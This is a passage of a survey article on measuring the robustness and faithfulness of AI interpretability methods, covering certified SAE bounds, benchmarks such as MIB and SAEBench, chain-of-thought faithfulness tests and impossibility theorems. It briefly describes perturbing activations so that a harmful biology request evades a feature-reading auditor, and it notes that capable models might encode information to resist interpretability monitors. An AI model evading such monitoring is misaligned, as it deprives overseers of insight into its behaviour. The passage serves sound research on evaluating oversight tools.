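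One of the paper's examples uses the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", and one permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". Ladner and Althoff searched the resulting box for a point that suppresses four biological features active at "culture". All four dropped out of the top eight features, and only three of the original eight remained. They present this as a way for a harmful request to get past an auditor who reads the features, but the point they found need not be the activation of any sentence a person could type.

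The verifier proves that a feature stays on the list by comparing the ranges of the features' scores. A feature among the top K is certain to stay there if fewer than K other features can reach its lowest possible score. The invented ranges below show the rule for K = 2.

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| "boredom" | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| "film review" | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| "frequency" | 0.8 | 1.9 |

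Only "film review" can reach 2.5, so "boredom" is certain to stay. Two features can reach 1.5, so "film review" is not. If S is the number of features certain to stay, the Jaccard index can never fall below

$$\underline{J}=\frac{S}{2K-S}$$

In the example this is 1/3. The rule is conservative because it treats the ranges as independent. If "frequency" scores highly only where "film review" scores even higher, "film review" never leaves the list, but the verifier cannot establish this from the ranges alone.

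### Training for verification

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the size of its possible errors over the whole box, which cut the certified gap by about 90 percent. The paper also reports that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10^779, which is the same 90 percent cut compounded over 768 dimensions. After training, the median certified gap was still 50.5, and the gap was at least 872 for a quarter of the test sentences.

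Training also made the SAE sparser. The average number of active features on unaltered sentences fell from 74.4 to 13.9, though the SAE reconstructed those sentences slightly less well.

Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20, which corresponds to a certified Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.08. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself is largely responsible. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21 percent of the paraphrases that replaced a single word, so a faithful list of features should sometimes change too.

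The 21 percent shows that some of the instability is warranted, but not how much, because a different next token may require only a few different features. The cautious rule for counting survivors also lowers the certified figure, and some of the WordNet replacements may have changed the meaning of the sentence.

### One layer at a time

Each proof covers one layer, and the main results are for GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose chaining the proofs. The verifier would calculate every output that one block can produce from its box, then check that they all lie inside the next block's box. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

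The guarantees quickly become much weaker as the boxes grow. In a separate test on the same layer, the two researchers let every activation value move by the same amount in either direction. The table gives the median certified gap for the original SAE and for matching SAEs trained for verification.

| Permitted change in each value | Original SAE | SAE trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
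| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Making the box five times as wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the certified gap by a factor of 160 for the original SAE and 191 for the trained version. The original looks more faithful when each value can move by 0.01, but the trained version does at the three larger sizes.

### Guarantees for selected words

Proofs about feature attributions usually concern explanations that select words without scoring them. These proofs aim to show whether the selected words alone determine the model's answer.

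*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines a selection of words as robust if the model's answer stays the same however the embeddings of the other words move within a permitted region. For "a sometimes tedious film", the selection "tedious" would be robust if no permitted change to the other three words altered the label "negative". The whole text is always a robust selection because no words are left to change, so La Malfa and colleagues look for the shortest robust selection, or the one with the lowest total weight if some words are weighted more heavily than others.

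One study compared its method with Anchors, which selects words and estimates how often the answer stays the same when the other words are randomly replaced with likely alternatives. On film-review sentences, Anchors' selections kept the answer the same 99.6 percent of the time for one type of network and 99.5 percent for another. But when a verifier checked the selections over boxes around each word's nearest neighbours in embedding space, it found only 12.5 percent robust for the first network and none for the second.

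These results are compatible because a single bad point refutes a guarantee, even if such points are rare. The bad point may also match no real word, as with the boxes used by Ladner and Althoff. The experiments covered only small sentiment classifiers and a few dozen texts. La Malfa and colleagues also note that Anchors was not designed to give such guarantees.

Another kind of guarantee covers changes in how many words the model sees, rather than changes to the words themselves. The model first reads only the words the explanation selects, with the rest masked. The selection is stable up to r words if revealing r or fewer of the masked words never changes the model's answer. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) proves this by averaging the model's answers over many randomly masked copies of the text. The guarantee applies to the averaged model,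 which is less accurate than the original if the masking is heavy. When each copy keeps only a quarter of the words, the method can certify stability for at most two revealed words.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace "never" with a probability. They measure how often the answer stays the same when up to r masked words are revealed at random. To estimate this share to within ε, with a probability of at most p of missing by more, they need

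$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random samples. With ε and p both at 0.05, that is 738 samples, whatever the size of the model or the length of the text. The method works on the original model and needs no access to its internals.

A high probability that the answer stays the same doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one possibility that changes it. Suppose a text has 40 tokens, the explanation selects 10 of them, and r is 5. There are 174,437 ways to reveal up to five of the other 30. If the answer stays the same in all 299 random samples, Jin and colleagues' method shows with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the possibilities change it. That could still be up to 1,744 possibilities.

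Jin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the words, including random choice. Stability rates differed clearly between the methods on images but much less clearly for RoBERTa on tweets, so a guaranteed score may not help much in choosing between explainers for text. The tests also mask words, so the previous section's problem with unfamiliar inputs applies to them too.

### Guarantees for circuits and averages

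In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits by removing components from a network one by one. They remove a component only if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's. In one version, the proof covers every small change to a given set of images. In another, it covers all the values that the components outside the circuit could take over a region of inputs, which addresses the worry that a circuit passes only because of how researchers chose to ablate those components.

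The certified circuits were robust in every case, by construction. Of the ordinary circuits, which the researchers found by testing sampled inputs, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent were robust to small changes in the images, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, with an average of 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on one dataset, but finding one there took almost 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. All the networks were small image models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

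*Certified Circuits* (2026), which also works with image models, instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. This protects against a circuit that depends on a few chance examples.

For larger models, guarantees about averages are easier to obtain than worst-case guarantees. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use an SAE to prove an upper limit on a language model's average prediction error. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the altered model's error. They then add the measured difference between the original and altered models, plus allowances for unfamiliar features and sampling error. If the total is lower than the error of a model that gives every token the same probability, they consider the SAE faithful enough to support a certificate.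 This worked for models as large as Llama 3 8B, but the threshold is easy to meet, and a limit on average error does not limit the error on the worst input.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that later layers of Llama 3 8B were easier to certify, whereas Ladner and Althoff found larger gaps in later layers of every model they tested, including a smaller Llama. The studies used different models and SAEs, so their results do not contradict each other. A layer can also have a low average error but a large maximum difference in any one activation value, so the choice of guarantee may affect which layer's features look trustworthy.

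### What a proof leaves open

Every one of these guarantees concerns a particular set, and each leaves out changes that someone might care about.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Set it covers | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and Althoff | Difference between layer and stand-in | Box around the activations of chosen paraphrases | A paraphrase outside the box |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Changes in the answer | Regions around the embeddings of unselected words | An added word |
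| Jin and colleagues | Share of cases in which the answer changes | Up to r masked words revealed | A synonym |
| Hadad and colleagues | Difference between network and circuit | Small changes to given images, or to activations outside the circuit | A new image |
| *Certified Circuits* | Changes in the circuit | Edits to the data used to find it | Changes to the images on which people use it |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Average prediction error | Texts from the same distribution as the test data | Any particular text |

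A verifier can't determine which set of input changes is appropriate. A guarantee over too small a set misses ordinary rewordings, while too large a set may force the explanation to include the whole input. For one ten-word film review in La Malfa and colleagues' paper, the shortest robust selection of words was the entire review when each embedding could move by just 0.1.

A large set can also include texts with a different meaning. *S-GBT* (2026), which certifies a classifier's answers rather than its explanations, treats a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that most such neighbours are not synonyms, so a proof over this set may require the classifier to give the same answer for texts whose correct answers differ.

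Researchers also choose sets partly because they are easy to verify. La Malfa and colleagues preferred boxes around neighbouring words to regions of a fixed radius, partly because verification was faster. Ladner and Althoff need boxes to chain their proofs efficiently. But there is no reason to expect all the points in a box to have the same meaning.

Researchers can prove a worst-case score without a verifier if the set is a short list of real texts. For example, a 20-word sentence with five acceptable synonyms for each word has 100 versions with one word replaced. Running the model and the explainer on all of them gives the exact worst case, provided the explainer always gives the same result for the same text. Researchers would still have to decide which synonyms are acceptable and whether one replacement is enough.

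## What do researchers report when no formula is agreed?

Researchers still have to compare explanation methods, so they use other measures in place of a standard formula. Some report several scores together or use a shared benchmark. Others check whether an explanation helps with a practical task, or design a test for one kind of explanation.

### Several measures side by side

Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, scored five attribution methods on five classifiers, using film reviews and tweets. They used four measures:

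- **Agreement** compares the top-ranked words with those that three machine-learning experts marked as important.
- **Robustness** is the average change in a word's score after an edit, so lower is better.
- **Consistency** uses copies of a classifier trained from different random starting points. It checks whether copies with similar attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word, also have similar explanations.
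- **Contrastivity** is how much the scores for one label differ from the scores for another.

They also subtract the robustness score from 1 and average it with the other three scores to get an overall score. The table gives the results for film reviews and TinyBERT, the smallest classifier. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the model's output score back through the layers to the words.

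| Method | Agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.877 | 0.006 | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.942 | 0.772 | 0.759 |
| SHAP | 0.414 | 0.036 | 0.900 | 0.645 | 0.731 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.622 |
| Attention weights | 0.166 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.155 | 0.580 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to the other four columns. The paper gives 0.698 for integrated gradients, but that value doesn't follow from its formula.

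Attention weights were the most robust explanation on every classifier and both datasets, but they have the lowest total here. Choosing by robustness alone would therefore mean picking a method that agrees poorly with people and hardly distinguishes between labels. But the totals depend on how much each measure counts. If robustness counted for 0.4 and the other measures for 0.2 each, SHAP (0.78) would overtake LRP (0.74).

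Two of the scores for attention also need care. Its consistency is nearly perfect because the measure compares explanations with attention weights, which are themselves the explanation here. Its robustness on film reviews may partly reflect how small the weights are. If the weights over a 200-word review add up to 1, the average change per word can't exceed 0.01, even if all the attention moves to different words. Small weights explain less of the result on tweets, where the limit for 15 words would be about 0.13 and attention still scored between 0.001 and 0.005.

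None of the four measures tests faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call agreement with experts "plausibility", so a method could do well on the total without describing the model correctly.

### A framework with five dimensions

The five-part framework of Barez and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, is broader. Each of its dimensions corresponds to a question about the explanation:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
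|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of ablation? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
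| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

Stability covers random seeds, settings and paraphrases. For seeds, researchers run the method several times and average the similarity of the results over all pairs of runs. For paraphrases, the framework has the consistency formula discussed with circuits. For settings, it divides the range of the results by their mean:

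$$\text{HP-Sensitivity}=\frac{\max_{\omega}\,\text{Metric}(\omega)-\min_{\omega}\,\text{Metric}(\omega)}{\text{mean of Metric}(\omega)}$$

Here ω is one combination of settings. If a circuit recovers 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 of a behaviour under three settings, the sensitivity is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Testing more settings can widen the range but never narrow it, so a method may look more stable if a study tests only a few.

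The definition of stability also assumes that researchers know which changes should not matter. This assumption is reasonable for a change of random seed, but less so for a change in the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues found that two kinds of ablation can test different claims about a circuit, so a large difference between their scores may be correct rather than a sign of instability.

Barez and colleagues say that their metrics are not the only correct ones, and they list other limitations. The thresholds may have no theoretical basis, yet the choice of threshold can change the result. For example, if ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference by 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.1 on four inputs, the circuit covers half of the inputs with a threshold of 0.5 but three quarters with a threshold of 0.3. Results also depend on the task, since a method that works well for factual recall may do poorly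 on reasoning. A full evaluation is resource-intensive, and the human studies are slow and subjective. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

It does not search for adversarial inputs. Its paraphrase formula takes an average, and its stability recommendations for SAEs list only agreement between seeds. Its recommendations for probes include changes of distribution under completeness.

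Robustness appears again among the open problems, but without a proposed measure. Barez and colleagues warn that monitoring tools that work on familiar inputs can get much worse after a distribution shift. They also treat the model itself as a possible adversary. If developers deploy or publish interpretability methods, a sufficiently capable model may learn to encode information in ways that resist them. A search over altered texts would not measure this resistance, because the change is in the model rather than the text.

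### Benchmarks that fix the choices

A benchmark can make results comparable by fixing the choices that a formula leaves open. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". It has four tasks and five models, and each test input comes with fixed corrupted inputs, so researchers can't choose the ones that suit their method. *MIB* also keeps some of the test data private and scores submissions on it.

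One part of MIB scores methods for finding circuits. Because a larger circuit nearly always recovers more of the model's behaviour, a researcher could raise the score by adding connections. MIB therefore asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's connections, and computes

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share k of the connections, and f is the recovery ratio from the section on circuits. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 if circuits of every size behave exactly like the model. A companion score integrates f itself, so it is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model.

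On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, which is about what the formula gives if circuits recover none of the model's performance until they contain half of its connections and then improve steadily up to the full model. Edge attribution patching scores 0.03 when it searches with the same kind of corrupted inputs that MIB uses for evaluation, but 0.29 when it searches with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected the matching inputs to do better because the search then resembles the test. Ju and colleagues found the same pattern for attributions.

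The convention also gives large circuits more weight than small ones. Half of the area lies between 50 and 100 percent of the connections, and only a tenth lies below 10 percent. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 10 percent and everything from 20 percent upwards would have a CMD of about 0.15, far better than random, even though it would never find a small circuit. Someone who wants a circuit small enough for people to understand would need to see the curve itself.

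A second part of MIB tests claims about what particular features store. For example, a researcher might claim that certain features record whether a sum requires carrying a one. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features the values they have for 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

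Fixed conventions have let different teams compete. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. Stability therefore helped the teams' scores, even though MIB does not score it separately.

MIB tests only a mild distribution shift. The private test set for IOI contains names and objects that are not in the public data, but the task is the same. The circuit scores use fixed inputs, with no search for the worst-case input. The part on features also leaves out every example that the model gets wrong, which would include any adversarial input that succeeded in changing the model's answer.

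### Success at a practical job

Without an agreed formula, researchers can also test an explanation by using it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight metrics to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including two that resemble practical tasks.

One of these tasks is to remove knowledge from a model. Researchers find the SAE features that are more active in biology texts than in ordinary ones and force them to negative values whenever they activate. The SAE scores well if the model then gets more biology questions wrong but still answers questions on other subjects correctly. Nobody has to decide how similar two explanations are, because the score depends only on how the model's answers change.

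The other task is to remove a spurious correlation. Researchers train a probe to identify professions, using data in which profession and gender always coincide, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the features most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the probe identifies professions. If the features isolate gender, removing a few of them should be enough to stop the probe from relying on it.

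Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that better scores on standard measures did not reliably lead to better practical results. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, were slightly worse than other designs at reproducing the model's activations with few features, but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

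An explanation's success depends on the task, so it does not replace a general measure. A set of gender features could be enough to correct a probe that predicts profession and still miss many references to gender. Simpler methods also outperformed sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks. Success on a task therefore shows that an explanation is useful, but not that it is the best available account of the model.

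SAEBench fixes the metrics, the datasets and the numbers of features to remove, but like MIB it tests robustness only indirectly. The profession probe comes closest to testing distribution shift, because it learns a correlation that researchers then try to remove. But the shift affects the probe, and the metric does not measure whether the SAE's features stay the same on unfamiliar text. None of the eight metrics searches for adversarial edits or compares a text's features with those of its paraphrase. A researcher could add such a test by repeating the biology questions in different words.

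### A curve instead of one number

Researchers can report results at several sizes of alteration instead of choosing one. Ladner and Althoff, discussed in the previous section, did this and found that the original SAE beat the one trained for verification at the smallest size but not at the larger ones, a difference that a single number would have hidden.

Researchers who reduce the curve to its average height face the same choice again. In the following invented example, two attribution methods start with identical explanations, and researchers measure the overlap of the top words after each synonym swap.

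| Method | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average height is 0.90 for A and 0.76 for B up to two swaps, and 0.65 for A and 0.69 for B up to four swaps. Method A is better for someone who expects light edits, and the full curve shows this. Researchers still have to choose the unit on the horizontal axis, and the curves would look different if they measured the edits with a sentence encoder instead of counting words.

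### Tests of written explanations

Written explanations need their own tests because two explanations can use different words and mean the same thing. Researchers often add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, they might add "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to B but its explanation discusses only the subject of the question, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

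*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version of the test that inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted word.

This test handles warranted change better than most formulas for attributions. A changed answer shows that something in the model changed, and the test requires the explanation to change too. A model that always gave the same reason would fail. But the test is informative only when the insertion changes the answer, so it will produce few useful cases for a model that random words rarely affect.

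Other tests apply to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers alter the reasoning instead of the input and let the model answer again:

| Test | Alteration | Sign of unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Introduce an error and continue from there | The answer stays the same |
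| Paraphrasing | Reword the reasoning and continue from there | The answer changes |

The first three tests are based on the idea that a model that relied on its reasoning should need it to reach the answer. But a model may be able to answer an easy question without the reasoning and still correctly describe how it would work out the answer. The paraphrasing test is closest to a robustness test, although it rewords the explanation instead of the input.

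Zaman and Srivastava report that Parcalabescu and Frank raised a more basic objection to all of these tests in 2023, which is that they check whether a model is consistent with itself and pay too little attention to its inner workings. The tests compare one output with another, but faithfulness concerns the relation between an output and the computation behind it. A model that mentions every unusual word in a question would pass the insertion test, whatever it bases its answer on. If inserting "allegedly" makes a model treat a witness as unreliable, and the model gives the witness's unreliability as its reason, that reason could be accurate. It would still fail the test because it does not mention "allegedly".

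Parcalabescu and Frank proposed an alternative called CC-SHAP. It calculates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the written reason, then compares the two sets of scores. If "tedious" contributes most to the answer but "film" contributes most to the reason, the CC-SHAP score is low. The test compares what the outputs depend on, not only the outputs themselves. But it relies on SHAP to calculate the contributions, so any error in them carries over to the result.

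### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a metric against cases where they already know which explanation is better. Zaman and Srivastava create such cases by editing the facts stored in a model.

They take a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and make two edited models. One treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as the capital. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The reason "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should therefore give it a higher score than the London reason when applied to the Berlin model. The diagnosticity of a metric F is how often it does so:

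$$D(F)=P\big(F(u)>F(v)\;\big|\;u\text{ is more faithful than }v\big)$$

Choosing between u and v at random would give 0.5. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP, reason after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
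| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

No metric reliably beat the baseline on every task and model. Paraphrasing did best, with a significant advantage in five of eight cases, including a fourth task based on analogies, but its highest score was 0.609. The filler test was right for 82 percent of the fact-checking pairs with Qwen and 28 percent with Gemma, so a result from one model may not hold for another. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting reasoning short can leave unfamiliar, nonsensical text. The model's reaction to that text may then hide the effect they want to measure, as with masked words in attribution tests.

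The zeros for word insertion, like the other low scores for yes-or-no tests, show that such tests rarely separate two reasons, not that they favour unfaithful ones. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a metric that ties on 97 percent of the pairs and is right about the rest scores 0.03 without ever preferring the wrong reason. With Qwen on fact-checking, early answering scored 0.030 as a yes-or-no verdict and 0.752 when it used the change in the model's confidence.

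The known answers are not entirely certain either. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the reasons themselves instead of using the models' own. To check the edits, they tested whether the faithful reason was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. On the analogy task, this was true of fewer than half of the pairs, so the scores there may not show much about the metrics. The multi-step task had only 200 questions, so a score must reach about 0.57 to be distinguishable from chance.

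Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they know. Mueller and colleagues trained one to perform IOI with a known circuit. Measuring the effect of each connection directly gave the best circuits for GPT-2 according to CMD, at 0.02. On the model with the known circuit, the same method was worse than random scores at identifying the right connections (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). The researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain some of its poor results. The comparison shows that a method that does well on CMD in one model may not find the true circuit in another, but it does not prove that CMD is wrong, because the models also differ.

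Chanin, one of SAEBench's original contributors, ran a similar check on six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He repeated each evaluation on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and compared some of the scores with the ground truth on artificial data built from 16,384 known features.

Two metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. The second checks whether removing the features for one class harms only the probe for that class. When researchers removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With 50 features removed, one SAE averaged 0.094 on targeted probe perturbation, but the scores of two SAEs, each measured once, would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On the artificial data,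 when many features were removed, the score for spurious correlation removal fell as the SAEs got closer to the truth.

The most reliable evaluation was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5. Even this version did not reliably separate SAEs of similar design. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation between runs. Agreeing on a metric makes results comparable, but small differences between them may still be noise.

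### What a study needs to report

Until researchers agree on a formula, they can at least state the choices that determine their results. The table lists six of these choices and fills them in for Mersha and colleagues' robustness score.

| Choice | What to state | Mersha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation type | The kind of explanation, the method and the model | Word scores from five attribution methods on five classifiers |
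| Neighbourhood or shift | The permitted edits and their limits, or the two datasets | Masking, synonym swaps, deletions and other edits to high- or low-scoring words, with no stated limit |
| Distance | How the study compares two explanations | Absolute change in each word's score, with a missing word counted as zero |
| Control for model change | Whether the label, confidence or activations had to stay similar | None in the formula |
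| Aggregation | Mean, maximum or another rule, over edits and over texts | Mean over words, then over texts |
| Search effort | The number of versions tried and the search method | One altered version per text in the formula, with no search for the worst case |

The second row strongly affects this score. If an edit deletes a word with a score of 0.6, the formula counts the whole 0.6 as a change, even if every other score stays the same. If the edit replaces another word with a synonym, the change may be close to zero. Another team could apply the same formula to the same five methods with a different mix of deletions and synonyms and get very different values.

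## Could one general definition cover every case?

Word scores, circuits and written reasons take very different forms, but people use all of them for some purpose. A definition could therefore ignore their form and measure how much they help. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) proposes a definition of this kind that also covers robustness.

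### Scoring an explanation by how much it helps

The definition needs a target model, which is whoever or whatever receives the explanation. It can be a person or a simple program such as a linear classifier. Researchers measure the target model's error rate on a task, give it the information from the explanation, and measure its error rate again. They do this on an ordinary sample of inputs, $S_T$, and on a sample $S_R$ from what the 2017 paper calls the adversarial distribution. If e is the error rate before the explanation and e′ the error rate after it, the method that produced the explanation is (δ, γ)-interpretable when

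$$e'(S_T)\le\delta\,e(S_T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad e'(S_R)-e'(S_T)\le\gamma\,\big(e(S_R)-e(S_T)\big)$$

The first condition concerns performance and the second robustness. Lower values of δ and γ are better.

Suppose the target model is a reader who has to predict how a classifier will label film reviews. The reader makes some predictions, studies explanations of other reviews, and then predicts again. The error rates below are invented.

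| Test texts | Error before | Error after | Gap from ordinary reviews, before | Gap from ordinary reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| Film reviews with adversarial edits | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The explanations halve the reader's errors on ordinary reviews, so δ is 0.5. If $S_R$ consists of the edited reviews, γ is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. If it consists of restaurant reviews, γ is 0.15/0.05, or 3.

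This definition avoids two problems of the formulas that compare explanations. The constant explainer gives the reader no information, so the errors stay the same and both values are 1, which means no improvement. The definition also doesn't penalize warranted change, because it doesn't measure whether two explanations are alike.

The definition is also very broad. In *TIP*, a longer version of the work, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) list adversarial attacks, changes of domain and random noise as possible sources of $S_R$. But the definition is this broad because it leaves the target model, the task and both distributions to the user. The example has two values of γ for the same explanations and reader, and a different reader would produce others. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this and claim only that the definition ranks methods relative to a given target model and distribution.

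The robustness condition also has problems. A reader who starts by guessing is wrong half the time on every kind of text, so the gap before the explanation is zero. An explanation that cuts the reader's error rate to 0.10 on ordinary reviews and 0.20 on edited ones helps a great deal on both, but no value of γ satisfies the condition. In the table of existing methods in *TIP*, 7 of the 13 entries have a γ of 0, the best possible value, because nobody tested them on a second distribution.

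An explanation can also help without being faithful. In one case in *TIP*, a semiconductor engineer read a short list of rules derived from production data, found a fault in the gas flows and raised the share of good wafers from 80 to 81 percent. The share of bad wafers fell from 20 to 19 percent, so δ is 0.95. This is evidence that the rules were useful, but they could have been just as useful if they had misdescribed the model behind them. The definition measures faithfulness only if the task is to predict the model itself, as in the example with the reader.

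Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that the robustness condition would be unnecessary if researchers could test on the whole target distribution, since low error across all realistic inputs already implies robustness. This holds for average error but not for the worst case, because a low average still allows large errors on a few inputs, and an attacker looks for those inputs.

### Theorems about feature attribution

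Several mathematical results suggest that a general definition faces a deeper obstacle than lack of agreement. The best known, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), concerns attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

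Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output, and has only the attribution to go on. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of being right in each of the two cases, for the least favourable model. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

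For example, in a model with one feature, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. If the output at x is 0.6 and the baseline average is 0.1, the score is 0.5, whether the output is rising or falling at x. Changing the model only far from x can raise the average to 0.6, which reduces the score to zero even though the outputs near x stay the same.

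The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the possible models include fairly simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but this does not cover a word that the attribution treats only as present or absent.

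The theorem is about the worst model in a large class, and the results might be better for trained models. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

A researcher can still calculate max-sensitivity for SHAP and compare it with another method's, because the theorem does not concern how an attribution responds to an altered input. The theorem does limit what the researcher may conclude from a good result, since a stable attribution can still be an unreliable guide to the model's behaviour near x. Querying the model directly can answer a precise question about that behaviour. For models whose output cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate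 that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution can both provide recourse and be robust. Recourse means a change that a person could make to get a better decision, and an attribution provides it if the scores point towards such a change whenever one is within reach. An attribution is robust, in their sense, if it is continuous, so that it never jumps when the input changes slightly.

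One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let b be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the site requires b² to be at least 1, and the user can change b by at most 1.

- At b = 0.1, the only remedy is to make the person lighter. Raising b to 1 takes a change of 0.9, but lowering it to −1 would take 1.1.
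- At b = −0.1, for the same reason, the only remedy is to make the person darker.

Somewhere between these two pictures, the advice has to switch from "darker" to "lighter". If the advice changed continuously, it would have to pass through zero, which means "change nothing". That would be wrong, because the site rejects every picture in that range and each one could be changed so that the site accepts it.

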